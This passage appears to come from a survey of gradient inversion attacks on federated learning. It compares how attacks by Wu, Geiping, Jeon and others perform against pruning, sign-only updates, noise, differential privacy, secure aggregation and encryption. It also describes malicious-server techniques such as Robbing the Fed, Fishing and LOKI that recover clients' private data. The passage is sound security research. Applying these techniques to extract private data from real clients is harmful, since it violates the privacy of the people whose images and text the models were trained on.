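Attacks that adjust the generator's weights can recover actual pixels, but Guo and colleagues found that CI-Net, the one they tested, worked only on networks with sigmoid activations, which current image networks rarely use. Most inputs to the activation function lay between −2 and 2, where the sigmoid is nearly linear and so loses little information.

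### Defences that alter the update

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* included the first tests of such defences. Adding noise at a scale of 0.01 stopped the attack but cut the model's accuracy from 76.3 to 45.3 per cent. Pruning seemed likely to reduce accuracy much less, because the attack failed once clients set more than about 20 per cent of the gradient to zero. These results showed only that one search method failed, and Huang and colleagues later needed far heavier pruning to stop a better one.

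*Learning To Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that adapts to the defence. The server computes gradients for its own images on the joint model and applies the client's defence to those gradients. It then trains a small neural network to reconstruct each image from its altered gradient, and runs the network on the client's update to reconstruct the client's images. For batches, the training loss compares the reconstructed images with the real ones in whichever order gives the lowest error.

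They tested the attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 50,000 others for training. Clients sent only the sign of each gradient entry, or kept only the largest 1 per cent of entries, or added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table gives the mean squared error for single images on LeNet and for batches of four on a 20-layer ResNet:

| Network | Attack | No defence | Signs only | 99% pruned | Noise |
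|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Geiping and colleagues | 0.022 | 0.116 | 0.138 | 0.150 |
| LeNet | Jeon and colleagues | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.043 | 0.124 |
| LeNet | Wu and colleagues | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.012 |
| ResNet | Geiping and colleagues | 0.125 | 0.272 | 0.195 | 0.123 |
| ResNet | Jeon and colleagues | 0.086 | 0.236 | 0.231 | 0.229 |
| ResNet | Wu and colleagues | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.039 |

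A uniform grey picture, which requires no attack, has an error of about 0.06 on CIFAR-10, and most of the older attacks did worse than this against defended gradients. The trained attacker's error was well below 0.06 in every case. Its images from pruned LeNet gradients had a PSNR of about 15 decibels, enough to show the object but not to reproduce the image precisely.

The attacker needs suitable data, but not much of it. Results with 5,000 images were nearly as good as with 50,000, and even with 500 the attack beat both searches on defended gradients. The error was very high when the server had only images of other classes. Wu and colleagues reduced it by generating extra training images with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the ones they had. This brought the error on pruned gradients to 0.045, about the same as for Jeon and colleagues' attack, whose generator was trained on the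 right classes.

The method also works on text. It recovered 59 per cent of tokens in the right position from a BERT classifier with a frozen embedding table and 99 per cent of the gradient removed, while a gradient-matching attack recovered 6 per cent. The text tests used one sentence at a time and the image tests at most four images, so they don't show how the method performs on large batches or after many local steps.

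Du and colleagues nevertheless conclude that simple processing of the gradients is enough to defend against these attacks. They simulated 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round, and found that rounding each gradient entry to two bits defeated their attacks on an 18-layer ResNet and reduced accuracy by at most 5 per cent. Clipping large entries didn't help, even when it damaged the model. The target client trained on its ten images in one batch, which favoured the attacker and so strengthens the result for rounding.

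Du and colleagues didn't test an attacker trained on rounded gradients. Wu and colleagues' attack succeeded when clients sent only signs, which contain less information than two-bit values, so an attacker with similar data could probably handle rounding too. Another of Du and colleagues' tests also gives reason for caution, because an attack designed for compressed gradients scored 0.091 on a pruned transformer trained on CIFAR-100, which counts as a leak by their standard.

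### Differential privacy

Pruning and rounding gradients doesn't guarantee protection against future attacks. Record-level differential privacy protects single records against any attacker if ε is small and the client adds the noise itself, but it doesn't stop property inference. The standard deviation of the noise isn't enough to tell how strong the protection is. In Wu and colleagues' tests, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 hardly hindered the attacker, probably because thousands of gradient entries carry overlapping information about the same pixel, so a trained network can average out much of the noise.

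The noise also limits the model. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, bound the remaining gap between the trained model's loss and that of a model trained without noise by

$$\frac{\eta\, l\, a^2 \sigma^2}{2c}$$

η is the learning rate, $a$ the clipping threshold and σ the noise scale, while $l$ and $c$ describe how sharply the loss curves. Doubling σ quadruples the bound, and longer training doesn't remove it. The result assumes a bowl-shaped loss. Strong noise removed most of the model's usefulness in Bertoli's soybean test.

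Ren and Zhang propose adding noise only at right angles to the gradient, so that the update keeps a fixed cosine similarity with the true gradient and training still moves in a useful direction. They report a better balance of accuracy and protection on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and chest X-rays. None of the five attacks they list was trained on gradients with this defence applied, and earlier defences failed against attacks trained that way.

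### Secure aggregation and encryption

Secure aggregation in effect enlarges the batch. If 100 clients each train one step on ten images, an honest-but-curious server has to separate 1,000 images. That is far more than in the gradient-matching results above, and more than the batch of 128 on which the 2026 peeling attack still worked well. The protection is weaker with few clients, or with large language models, where an attacker can recover whole batches of text from the gradients.

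A malicious server can get around secure aggregation. It can send weights that keep a layer's neurons from firing to every client except the target. Those clients' gradients for the layer are then zero, so the sum contains only the target's gradient. Guo and colleagues also describe LOKI, in which the server gives each client different convolutional filters so that it can separate their contributions. Secure aggregation therefore needs a check that all clients received the same model, but even a shared model can contain a layer designed to leak client data.

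Secret sharing adds messages and computation. Du and colleagues write that this overhead grows exponentially with the number of clients, but in Google's production system the server's work grew only quadratically.

Homomorphic encryption, which Phong and colleagues proposed, hides each update without reducing accuracy. But encrypting and sending millions of values takes much more computation and bandwidth, and Ren and Zhang still list both overheads as substantial in November 2026. Clients must decrypt the joint model to train it, so attacks that use only that model still work, such as membership inference by a fellow client or the generator attack of Hitaj and colleagues. Combining encryption with differential privacy protects both the individual updates and the joint model, but it has the drawbacks of both methods.

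### Would clients notice a malicious server?

Malicious servers recover the most under realistic conditions. Guo and colleagues tested Robbing the Fed, which inserts a fully connected layer with cut-off biases. With 1,000 neurons and batches of 64, it recovered 60 of 64 CIFAR-10 images and 61 of 64 ImageNet photographs exactly. They also tested Fishing, where the server changes the last layer so that one record dominates the gradient. Batch size did not affect Fishing, and it worked better on trained models, whereas ordinary gradient matching works worse on them.

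Zhu and colleagues found that Robbing the Fed also produced clear images after five local epochs and with batches of 50. They still concluded that no attack was effective in realistic training, partly because an 18-layer ResNet with the attack's added layer failed to learn. The attack also failed with the layer in front of a smaller convolutional network, probably because the layer's large weights made training unstable. But a server needs only one round to steal a client's images, so a model's failure to learn would do little to stop a server that only wants the images.

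Papers disagree about malicious servers mainly over whether clients would detect them. Du and colleagues consider such servers an excessive assumption because clients could easily notice a strange layer or large changes to the weights. Shi, Kotevska and colleagues (2024), in *Dealing Doubt*, call them realistic and far more harmful to privacy. *TIGER* (2026) describes the attacks as possibly detectable when clients can audit the model or the protocol, but a phone's owner never sees the architecture.

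Guo and colleagues recommend that clients check each model for changes before training. This would catch an added layer if the client knows what the model should look like. Changes to the weights are harder to spot, because training itself changes the weights in every round. Carletti and colleagues report that newer attacks modify the model in ways that are hard to detect, and that clients still lack defences they could run themselves against a server that hides its changes.
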